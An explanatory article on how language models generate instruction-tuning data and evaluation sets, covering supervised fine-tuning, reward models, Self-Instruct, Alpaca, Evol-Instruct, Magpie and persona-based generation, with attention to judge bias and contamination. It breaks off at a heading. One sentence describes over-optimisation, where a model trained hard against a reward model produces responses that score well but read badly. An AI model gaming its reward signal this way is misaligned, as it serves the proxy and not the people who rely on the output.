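# Generating instruction-following training data and evaluation sets with language models

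## What language models can supply in training and testing

Instruction data are pairs of requests and good responses that developers use to teach a language model to do what users ask. In the early 2020s, people wrote these pairs, compared models' responses, and wrote and marked the tests. Language models now do much of this work, and the text they write for training or testing is called synthetic data. It costs far less than human work, but when the same model, or a closely related one, produces both the training material and the test, a high score may partly reflect patterns that the two share.

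### From continuing text to following instructions

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, most of it from the web. The model learns only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. The result, called a base model, can only continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of such questions is a plausible text.

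OpenAI met this problem in its first commercial product, which gave customers access to a base model called GPT-3. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might simply write more phrases like the request, according to Fortune (2022). Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, similarly said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 might start discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the prompt were a fragment of some web page. InstructGPT, the version OpenAI had trained further, began its reply "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

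The first step in turning a base model into an instruction-following one is supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue to train the base model with the same next-token objective, but only on instruction data. Special markers show where the request ends and where the response begins and ends. The training error usually counts only the response tokens, so the model learns to write responses, not requests. It also learns when to stop, which base models do badly. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that plain GPT-3 usually answered instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on.

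The amount of data can be small. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this step. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put all later training at under 2% of the computation and data of the first stage, and described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Lambert thinks this description still fits light training recipes but no longer fits the leading models, whose later training now takes a large amount of computation. If a base model already has most of the ability, a well-chosen prompt may get usable instruction data out of the model itself. Self-Instruct, the method of Wang and colleagues, relies on that possibility.

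### Learning from comparisons

A demonstration gives the model one response to copy. It doesn't show which of two acceptable responses is better, or what to avoid. Developers provide that information with preference pairs, each made of two responses to the same instruction and a label for the better one.

Suppose a user asks a model, "Write a note asking my upstairs neighbour to turn the music down after eleven. Keep it under 60 words." A labeller picks response A, which opens with a friendly greeting and mentions the writer's early shifts, over response B, which is two curt sentences.

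A reward model turns many such choices into a score. It is usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced, so that it reads an instruction with a response and puts out one number, the reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Suppose the friendly note gets a reward of 2.0 and the curt one 0.8. The difference is 1.2, $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, and the probability that a labeller prefers the friendly note is 1/1.30, or about 77%. Equal rewards would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%. Because only the difference matters, rewards of 102.0 and 100.8 would also give 77%, and a single reward has no meaning without a zero point. Ouyang and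 colleagues set the zero point so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average reward of 0.

Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices that labellers made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The penalty is about 0.26 if the labeller chose the friendly note and about 1.46 if the labeller chose the curt one. In the second case, the adjustment pushes the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. To get many pairs efficiently, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

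The language model then writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard against it can produce responses that score well but read badly (over-optimisation). Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the pairs.

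In the InstructGPT project, labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models, which stand in for labellers, predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models learned more than the tastes of particular individuals. But a single label is still noisy, and a different labeller would reverse roughly one comparison in four.

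### Training, development and unseen sets

The training set is the data the model is trained on. A development set contains test items that developers consult while choosing data, methods or checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). An unseen set contains test items that influenced neither the training data nor any choice made before the final measurement.

InstructGPT shows how heavily researchers can rely on a development set, which Ouyang and colleagues called the validation set. They chose the final version of their fine-tuned model by its reward-model score on that set. They also used the set to strengthen a baseline, plain GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the text that, placed before a request, would best get GPT-3 to answer it, and the team kept the prefix with the highest reward on the validation prompts. Although this put no validation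 prompts into the training data, scores on those prompts no longer gave an unbiased estimate for new ones, because the researchers had kept whatever happened to do well there. The main results therefore came from a third set of prompts, written by customers with no prompts in the training data.

Whether a test set is unseen depends on how it has been used. If a team uses it even once to choose between two checkpoints, it becomes a development set, although the model never trained on it.

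Open-ended requests seldom have one right answer, so the usual measure is the win rate, the share of instructions on which a model's response beats that of a fixed reference model. The largest InstructGPT model had a win rate of 85% against plain GPT-3, but 71% against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. A win rate therefore depends on the reference model, and it can also change with the choice of instructions or graders.

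### What people supplied, and why researchers looked elsewhere

About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked responses and rated the final test outputs for InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors had to write the first ones because customers rarely sent instruction-like requests to a model that could not follow them. The reward model's training set alone contained 33,000 prompts.

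Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. At those prices, one comparison for each of 33,000 prompts would cost at least $33,000 with human labelers and under $330 with a model. Datasets have also grown, and Lambert puts a strong supervised fine-tuning stage at around a million prompts, about eighty times as many as InstructGPT used.

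Money would not have solved the problem of coverage. Before InstructGPT, researchers had assembled large public collections of human-made tasks, such as FLAN and T0, and rephrased them as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each of these two and compared the results with their own fine-tuned baseline on customers' prompts. The FLAN version had a win rate of about 30% and the T0 version about 27%, while InstructGPT had 73%. They attributed this partly to such collections favouring tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

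Wang and colleagues found a similar narrowness in human task writers, who tend to produce the research field's familiar exercises when asked for new instructions. Inventing a new task takes imagination and solving it takes expertise, and the same person may not have both. More recently, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that as models approach human performance in a domain, human feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve them. This argument is more speculative than the other two, and it has little force for a note to a neighbour, where the human reader's reaction is what matters.

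### One request through four roles

A language model can take over any of four jobs:

- author of instructions, which invents the requests;
- author of answers, which writes the responses that another model will copy;
- annotator, which labels the better response in a pair;
- author or grader of tests, which writes the test items, judges the responses, or both.

Language models have replaced human work more fully in some tasks than in others. Lambert reports that synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic experiments find that preference labels from models work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still pay for human labels and regard them as a competitive advantage. In testing, models now do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and establish the correct answers.

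Here, one model fills all four roles for the note about the music. It is the teacher, and the model in training is the student.

The developers begin with a seed set, a small collection of requests written by people, such as "Write an email to my landlord about the broken boiler." They show the teacher a handful of these and ask for more. The teacher's output includes the request about the upstairs neighbour, including the 60-word limit. The teacher then writes the answer. The note opens with a wish that the neighbour is well and closes with thanks for their understanding. After fine-tuning on thousands of similar answers, the student writes notes with the same structure.

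The next step is annotation, in which the student writes two versions of the note and the teacher picks the better one. Developers may want this label to imitate what a human labeller would choose, including the disagreements between labellers, or they may use it as the training signal without claiming that it imitates people (AI feedback). In either case, if the teacher picks the version with the warmer opening for most requests of this type, the reward model learns to score warm openings higher, and the student learns to write them.

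Finally, the developers ask the teacher for new test items. It writes, "Write a message asking my flatmate to do the washing-up. Keep it under 60 words." This is nearly the same exercise as one in the training data, though it isn't contamination in the ordinary sense, because no test item appears there, either copied or reworded. The teacher then judges the student's message against one from a reference model and picks the one that opens warmly, which raises the student's win rate.

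The student may really have improved, since plenty of flatmates would respond better to the warm message. But the win rate cannot distinguish improvement from imitation of the teacher's manner, and the test never accounts for a user who wanted two curt sentences. If the developers compare five versions of the student on this test and keep the best, they also turn it into a development set. Only the word limit is independent of the teacher's taste, because it is a checkable constraint that a program can verify by counting up to 60 words.

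People can also make a test less independent of the training data. InstructGPT's contractors both produced the training labels and rated the test outputs, and a customer who wrote prompts for both the training and test sets could have carried personal habits from one to the other. Ouyang and colleagues therefore split the prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets, and hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first.

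The same precautions are harder to take with a model. A random split of one teacher's output leaves the same author on both sides, so the equivalent of dividing by customer is a test from another source, and the equivalent of the second group of labellers is a different judge, preferably a human one. Researchers have partly taken these precautions. Wang and colleagues wrote their seed tasks without reference to their test set. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used one pool of prompted models both to label training pairs and to compute win rates, then compared the resulting rankings with those from human labels and human graders. Comparison with people matters because human and model labels have different kinds of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy with little bias, while synthetic preference data have little noise and more bias. More labels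 will average out noise but not bias, and when the same model is both annotator and judge, the test shares its bias and cannot reveal it.

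## Growing an instruction set from a few human examples

Self-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues published in December 2022, expands a small seed set into a large body of instruction data. Given a few existing tasks, a language model writes similar ones and then solves them. In the original experiment, people supplied only 175 worked examples, and plain GPT-3 generated the rest of the data and was then fine-tuned on it.

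Each task in Self-Instruct has an instruction, such as a request to sort a list in ascending order, and at least one instance. An instance is a worked example with an input (an unsorted list) and an output (the sorted list). Some tasks, such as writing an essay about school safety, need no input.

### Inventing the tasks and solving them

Wang and colleagues wrote the 175 seed tasks with other members of their laboratory and gave each task one instance. Twenty-five were classification tasks, in which the output must be one of a few fixed labels such as "positive" and "negative".

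To get new instructions, a program draws eight from the pool at random, six written by humans and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. It puts them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks:" and ends the prompt with "Task 9:". A base model can do this because it only has to continue a list. The program cuts GPT-3 off when it reaches task 16, so each request yields at most seven new instructions. Wang and colleagues included the two generated examples to add variety. Using mostly human-written examples presumably keeps the list from drifting towards whatever GPT-3 writes most readily.

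GPT-3 then labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. The prompt contains 31 seed instructions (12 classification tasks and 19 others), each followed by the question "Is it classification?" and the right answer, then the new instruction with the same question.

Whether the task is classification determines how GPT-3 writes the instances. For other tasks, it works input-first. GPT-3 is given several complete tasks as examples, generates an input for the new instruction, and then generates the output. This order worked poorly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, so almost every instance had the same label. A student model could get most of those examples right by always giving that label.

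Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification tasks. In this output-first version, GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input for each label, so the grammar task gets an ungrammatical sentence as well as a grammatical one.

### The filter and what it measures

A new instruction joins the pool only if its wording differs enough from that of every instruction already there. The measure is ROUGE-L, which researchers first developed for comparing automatic summaries with human ones. It depends on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has $L$ words, the new instruction has $m$ words and the old one has $n$, then

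$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The series covers a share $P$ of the new instruction and a share $R$ of the old one. The score runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for identical texts. Self-Instruct rejects a new instruction that scores 0.7 or more against any instruction in the pool.

Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea" and GPT-3 generates "Write a short poem about the sea". The old instruction has six words and the new one has seven. All six old words appear in the new instruction in the same order, so $L$ is 6 and the score is 12/13, or 0.92. The program rejects the new instruction. If GPT-3 instead generates "Compose verses on the ocean", the only shared word is "the". The score is 2/11, or 0.18, so the new instruction passes even though the task is the same.

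The filter also rejects instructions that are worded similarly but describe different tasks. "Translate this sentence into French" and "Translate this sentence into Korean" share four of their five words and score 0.8, so the pool can hold only one of them, although they require quite different knowledge. Because ROUGE-L measures only wording, a pool that passes the filter has varied phrasing but not necessarily varied tasks.

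The remaining rules are simpler. The program drops instructions that are too short, too long, or mention things a text model can't handle, such as images and graphs. It also removes duplicate instances, instances that give different outputs for the same input, and outputs that merely repeat the input. None of these rules checks whether an answer is right.

### What GPT-3 produced

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances and cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks. The outputs were short, averaging 19 words.

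To measure quality, one of the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen instructions with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All the parts were valid in only 54%. With a sample of 200, that last figure could easily be off by seven points, and another judge might have been stricter.

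Some of the failures are comic. GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python code that return a salary. One instruction is to identify which of several job candidates has the highest salary. The input lists a row of consecutive numbers for each candidate, and the output is "Highest salary".

A model can improve by training on its own work even though nearly half of that work is flawed. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct. A base model first has to learn the form of a response, and even a wrong answer of suitable length teaches it to answer a request and then stop.

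GPT-3 couldn't reliably stop at the end of an answer, so the prompts for writing instances contained finished examples, each followed by the word "Task:". When GPT-3 wrote that word itself, the program cut the text there. The student model then trained on answers that ended where they should.

An experiment from the same month shows what can happen without such help. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) generated data with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions, and compared it with data written partly or entirely by plain GPT-3. They trained a smaller model on 2,000 examples of each kind. It scored 48.7 on a validation set when text-davinci-002 wrote both the tasks and the answers, 44.2 when plain GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, and 4.1 when plain GPT-3 wrote both.

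Plain GPT-3's answers often began correctly but then continued with repetitive or irrelevant text. That project's prompt for answers contained only the task and the word "Output:", with no worked examples. The two projects differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that Self-Instruct's prompts and cut-off rule account for much of the difference in answer quality.

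Instructions can also be strange and still useful. *Unnatural Instructions* got good results although only 113 of 200 sampled examples (56.5%) were fully correct. One faulty example was supposed to include a list of countries and capitals but gave only a clue about a capital on two continents. The output, Istanbul, fitted the clue except that Istanbul isn't Turkey's capital.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) tests this more directly by replacing the instructions in LIMA, a small, carefully chosen instruction dataset, with text that looks garbled to people but still carries meaning for a model. Models trained on this version had an average win rate of 48.8% against models trained on the original, where 50% would be a tie. Random or empty instructions gave much worse results. A student model can apparently learn from badly worded instructions as long as they still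 relate to the answers. The experiment doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless.

### Results on existing research tasks

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the generated data and tested it on Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of research tasks with written instructions. The test portion has 119 tasks with 100 instances each, and none of them are in the collection's own training portion. The score is again ROUGE-L, this time between the model's answer and a reference answer, multiplied by 100.

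| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on the human-made T0 tasks | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 trained on its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 trained on the Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 trained on those tasks and Self-Instruct data | 51.6 |

The rise from 6.8 to 39.9 is the paper's best-known result. However, ROUGE-L heavily penalises a model that doesn't stop, and Wang and colleagues ran the models without a stop rule in this test. If the reference answer is the single word "positive" and the model writes "positive" followed by 49 other words, it scores 2/51, or about 4 out of 100, despite having the right answer. T5-LM, which also had no instruction tuning and is about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size, scored 25.7. A good part of the 33-point gain therefore probably came from learning to stop, and less from learning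 to do the tasks.

The comparison with InstructGPT covers only InstructGPT-001, an early commercial version that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, without the later reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues chose it because its training was the closest to their own. They excluded the stronger versions from this test because OpenAI had trained those on more recent user data, which probably included the test items.

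Still, a model trained on its own output came within a point of one trained on paid contractors' work, and it beat the same base model trained on T0's human-made tasks.

### The 252 new tasks

Because research tasks are a poor guide to everyday requests, some of the authors wrote a second test of 252 tasks. They listed areas in which people might use a language model, such as email, social media, entertainment, office work and programming, and wrote instructions for each, with one instance per instruction. They deliberately varied length and style, and some tasks involve tables, code or equations. One task is to plan a west-coast road trip from San Diego to Los Angeles, and another is to translate a formula in first-order logic into plain English.

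Many of these need specialist knowledge, so two of the people who wrote them graded the models' answers. The graders saw the answers in random order without the models' names. They gave an A for a satisfying answer, a B for an acceptable one with minor flaws, a C for a relevant answer with serious errors, and a D for an irrelevant or useless one. They agreed well on whether an answer was acceptable (an A or a B), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

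By that standard, the Self-Instruct model was 5 percentage points behind InstructGPT-001 and well ahead of GPT-3 trained on T0 or on Super-NaturalInstructions. Later versions of InstructGPT did better still.

Wang and colleagues used the same tasks to find out how much generated data a model needs. They trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes, starting with just the 175 seeds. Quality rose with sample size but almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions, less than a third of the full set.

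Improving the outputs helped the student when adding more data no longer did. The student improved by 10% when InstructGPT-003, then the best general model available, rewrote all the outputs but kept GPT-3's instructions and inputs. This fits the check of 200 samples, in which the output was the part most often wrong.

To check how new the test tasks were to the trained model, Wang and colleagues compared each seed instruction with the most similar instruction in each test set in an appendix. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions and 0.34 for the 252 tasks. One instruction, "answer the following question", appeared word for word in both the seeds and the 252 tasks, but the questions after it were different.

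The check rules out wholesale copying from the seeds, but little else. Like the filter, it can miss paraphrases. For example, a seed that asks for a poem about the sea and a test item that asks for verses on the ocean would score 0.18, below both averages. The check also covers only the 175 seeds, not the 52,445 instructions that GPT-3 generated from them and was trained on.

The seeds and the 252 tasks also came from the same small group of people, who were looking for interesting practical uses for a language model in both cases. That may be why the second average is higher. It may also have given the Self-Instruct model an advantage over models trained on research tasks, although the customer prompts used to train InstructGPT were also practical requests.

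### Teachers that already followed instructions

*Unnatural Instructions* began with even fewer human examples, fifteen in five groups of three. Each prompt showed the teacher one group and asked for a fourth example. The teacher generated tasks with a good deal of randomness to make them varied, and generated answers by always taking the most probable next token to make them accurate. It then reworded the instructions, which more than tripled the size of the dataset.

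Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made the method famous with *Alpaca*. They took the 175 seeds from Self-Instruct, simplified the procedure, and had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the answers. They then used this data to train LLaMA 7B, a small model that Meta had just released to researchers. Training took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

| | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions | Alpaca |
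|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples | 175 | 15 | 175 |
| Teacher | plain GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| Student | GPT-3 | T5-LM, 11 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters |
| Generated data | 82,439 instances | 68,478 examples, or 240,670 with rewordings | 52,000 examples |
| Cost of generation | about $600 | about 2 cents per example before rewording | under $500 |

The teacher's prior training affects what the experiments can prove. When GPT-3 improves on its own data, any gain comes from the seeds, the prompts and what GPT-3 had already learned. When LLaMA is trained on data from text-davinci-003, it also learns indirectly from the human demonstrations and comparisons used to train that teacher. The two cases are easy to mix up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites Self-Instruct as evidence that a stronger proprietary model can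 supply all the data for a smaller open one. That is a fair description of Alpaca, but in Self-Instruct GPT-3 was trained on data it had generated itself.

*Unnatural Instructions* has the best direct comparison of generated and human data. Honovich and colleagues trained the same model separately on 64,000 generated examples and on 64,000 human-written ones from the Super-NaturalInstructions training set. The model trained on human data scored higher on the Super-NaturalInstructions test, 54.0 to 51.9. On the other three benchmarks, the model trained on generated data scored higher or about the same, including 42.0 to 34.6 on LMentry, a test of basic language skills.

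Adding the rewordings raised the LMentry score to 50.7 but lowered the Super-NaturalInstructions score to 49.3. The large generated dataset copied the format of its fifteen seed examples, which came from Super-NaturalInstructions. Honovich and colleagues suspect that this helped on tests in that format and hurt elsewhere.

The main evidence for Alpaca was a human comparison with text-davinci-003 on the inputs of the 252 tasks, which AlpacaFarm later reused. Five student authors judged the answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Taori and colleagues said the result surprised them and warned that the test was limited in scale and variety.

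Many of the test requests are for writing such as emails and social media posts, where fluency matters more than knowledge, so a tie doesn't mean the models are equal. Alpaca wrote short answers, as its teacher did, but it invented facts more often. In one example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

### Seeds in 2025 and 2026

The original recipe now serves mainly as a baseline for newer methods, as in *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) and *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

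Luo and colleagues applied Self-Instruct to three small models, at least two of which had already been tuned to follow instructions. A stronger outside model checked the answers in every method they compared, so the differences came mainly from the questions. Self-Instruct raised the average score on four reasoning benchmarks by only 0.35 to 0.5 points. Human-written data raised it two to three times as much, but still by only about a point.

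One reason is that these models can already answer a request and stop, so the easiest improvement has already been made. Another is that a model left to invent its own questions tends to produce ones it is good at answering. Luo and colleagues estimated a model's separate skills in school mathematics before and after training on synthetic data. The model had improved at some strong skills, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra. Wang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that the gains might go mostly to tasks that are common in the teacher's original training text. *PIKA* (2025) also emphasizes difficulty, arguing that a large set of easy requests mostly teaches surface patterns.

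In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, the most direct successor, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) show the teacher two human seed prompts from the same subject area and ask it to list what they have in common, plan a new prompt, and only then write it. The seeds were about 4,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preference pairs for each set of instructions. The average win rate on two benchmarks was 46.8% with the human prompts, 47.4% with plain Self-Instruct and 53.9% with planning. Two language models served as judges. On one benchmark, the human prompts beat plain Self-Instruct under both judges, so the 0.6-point gap between the averages means little. Planning beat plain Self-Instruct by 6.5 points on average and scored higher under both judges.

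On mathematics and science questions with definite answers, planning raised the average score from 42.7% to 53.0%. Yu and colleagues then added a filter based on answers instead of wording. The teacher solves each of its own questions several times, and the program discards the question if the most common result differs from the teacher's original answer. This removed about two-fifths of the 5,000 examples and raised the score to 57.2%. The filter would still keep a question if the teacher made the same mistake every time.

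A seed for agents that work at a computer's command line now needs much more than a sentence. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each seed is a problem description, sometimes with a reference solution. The teacher uses the solution to write tests for a new task, but the agent never sees that solution. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) starts from 639 validated tasks, each with instructions, a working solution, a program that checks the result and a definition of the computer environment. Each new task has the same parts, so a program can test whether it works, which was not possible for most of GPT-3's 52,445 instructions.

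Some developers have stopped using example tasks as seeds. For *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian-language models, the seeds are subjects taken from Romanian web pages. The open model GPT-OSS-120B expands each subject into a fuller text, then writes both the request and the response. The developers wanted subjects that Romanian speakers write about, and did not try to verify the facts. These subjects rarely led to certain kinds of task, so the developers had the same model write those tasks without a seed.

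## Other ways to produce new instructions

Self-Instruct prompts a model with a few example tasks to generate new ones, which tend to resemble the examples. Researchers have since tried other starting points, such as an existing instruction to rewrite, an empty user turn in a chat, a description of a person, or a document that could serve as the answer. A good generator should produce instructions that cover what users ask for, differ from one another, and range from easy to hard.

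### Measuring coverage, variety and difficulty

To measure coverage, researchers need a record of real requests, such as chat logs. A model usually sorts the generated instructions into categories such as coding or advice, and researchers compare each category's share with its share in the logs. The result depends on how broad the categories are, since "writing" can include both a limerick and a funeral speech.

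A simple measure of variety takes the main verb of each instruction and its direct object, such as "write note" or "solve equation", and counts the distinct pairs. Another uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings usually get nearby vectors. If $e_i$ is the vector of instruction $i$, the distance to its nearest neighbour is

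$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert$$

A value near zero suggests a duplicate. The requests for a poem about the sea and for verses on the ocean share only one word, but they should be close by this measure.

For difficulty, researchers usually have a model rate each instruction, for example from 1 to 10.

These measures can give different results. A thousand requests to solve different equations contain a single verb-noun pair, even though the equations could range from primary school to university level. If the requests were instead for notes, toasts, lists and captions, they would contain many pairs but could all be easy.

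Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, linked the variety of training data to performance more directly. They placed a student model's mathematics training data on a map of embeddings, divided the map into cells, and found that the student was less accurate in cells with few examples. Their method picks two examples from opposite sides of a sparse cell, averages their embeddings, and has the student turn the average back into text. A teacher model then writes a new problem from that text and the two original examples.

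After training on 500 new problems generated from seeds the method chose, the student model, Mistral 7B, scored 62.0% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems. With 500 problems generated from random seeds, it scored 35.4%, the same as before training. With 4,500 problems, the scores were 74.6% and 72.3%, so the choice of seeds mattered more with fewer problems. The method skips empty cells, so it can add examples where the existing data are sparse, but not on subjects the data lack altogether.

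### Rewriting an instruction

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which aims mainly to make instructions more difficult. ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's 52,000 instructions over four rounds, using one of six prompts chosen at random for each instruction. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more reasoning steps, or adding input such as a table or code. The sixth produces a new instruction in the same domain but on a rarer subject.

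To add a constraint, the developers prompt ChatGPT to make the instruction "a bit harder" for AI systems, keep it reasonable for people, and add only 10 to 20 words. Given "Write a note asking my upstairs neighbour to turn the music down", ChatGPT might add "without mentioning the building's rules or threatening to complain to the landlord". The developers set the word limit to make the difficulty increase gradually, because they thought that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student model worse at everything else.

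ChatGPT then answers the new instruction. The program rejects the rewrite if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, if it copies phrases such as "rewritten prompt", or if the answer contains only punctuation and common function words. It also rejects a rewrite when the answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", which usually means that ChatGPT couldn't do the task, although a short letter of apology would also be rejected. This rule keeps out impossible tasks, but it also limits the difficulty to what ChatGPT can manage. After a rejection, the original instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt.

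The four rounds produced 250,000 instructions. The developers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them to create WizardLM, then compared it with Vicuna, the same base model trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Ten annotators ranked the models' answers to 218 instructions from forums and other public sources, without knowing which model wrote which. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's. On Vicuna's 80-question test, the difference was 3.8 points.

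Human annotators preferred ChatGPT to WizardLM overall, 40.8% to 28.0%, but preferred WizardLM on the hardest instructions, 42.9% to 35.0%. The second result is fragile because it comes from only part of a 218-item test, and GPT-4, as judge, preferred ChatGPT on the hard items. WizardLM's developers think the annotators were partly rewarding tidy formatting. The evidence that each round raised the difficulty is also somewhat circular, since ChatGPT both made the instructions harder and rated their difficulty.

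*Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) also automated the design of the rewriting prompt. A second model examines earlier rewrites and proposes several improved methods, and fixed rules detect failed rewrites.

### An empty user's turn

Evol-Instruct still needs instructions to rewrite. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gets instructions from a model without any seed instructions. It uses aligned models, which developers have already trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Such a model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then the request, then markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's.

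Magpie prompts a model with only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model usually continues with a request, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" The program stops the model at the end of the request, feeds the request back in the normal format, and collects the answer. Repeating the process gives different requests because the model's output is sampled randomly.

Strangely, this works even for models whose developers computed the training loss only on response tokens. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models still memorise something about the distribution of instructions, but they leave the question open.

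They generated 3 million examples with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at $0.12 per thousand, and 1 million with the 70-billion-parameter version, at $1.10 per thousand. They then trained the Llama-3-8B base model on different datasets. The table shows the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. A GPT-4 model judges the answers, and the win rate is adjusted for their length.

| Training data | Examples | Win rate | GSM8K |
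|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct with Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2% | not reported |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5% | 42.9% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 652,000 | 14.6% | 48.8% |
| Magpie, 70B teacher, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% | 47.9% |
| The same plus extra maths, code and reasoning | 450,000 | not reported | 63.1% |
| Official Llama-3-8B-Instruct | over 10 million | 22.9% | 71.7% |

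The comparison with the official model makes Magpie look more efficient than it is because, as with Alpaca, the student benefits from the teacher's training. The comparison with Self-Instruct is more informative. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the teacher for both, unfiltered Magpie data gave a win rate of 22.0%, against 7.2% for Self-Instruct. The Magpie dataset was three times as large, but size probably isn't the main reason for its higher win rate, since another synthetic dataset with 6.5 million examples reached only 9.1%.

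On a map of embeddings, Magpie's requests covered the whole area occupied by Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and one other synthetic dataset. But the student was far behind the official model in mathematics. Over half of the requests were for information, and few required reasoning. Xu and colleagues got the extra data in the table by putting a system prompt (general instructions that precede a conversation) before the empty turn. If the system prompt describes a chatbot for mathematics, the model tends to continue with a mathematics question.

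### Describing the person who asks

A persona, a short description of a person, can steer the request more precisely. A prompt might read, "Write a request that this person might make to a chatbot: a nurse on night shifts who lives below a drummer." The model may then write a request for a note about midday noise, which would be unlikely to come from a list of ordinary complaints about late-night music.

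Persona Hub, which Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab introduced in 2024, applies this at scale. *Polypersona* (2025) reports that it contains a billion personas drawn from web data. Its uses include mathematics, logical reasoning and general instructions. The public file has 200,000 personas, according to *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). Tülu 3, an open recipe for training chat models, also used persona-driven prompts.

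The tasks vary less than the number of personas suggests. For example, a nurse and a carpenter may get the same division problem, with hospital beds in one version and planks in the other. *DeepPersona* (2025) describes most synthetic personas as "shallow and simplistic". It used more detailed personas to simulate the citizens of a country, and their answers to a personality test were 17% closer to real data than those of ordinary simulated citizens.

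### Starting from the answer

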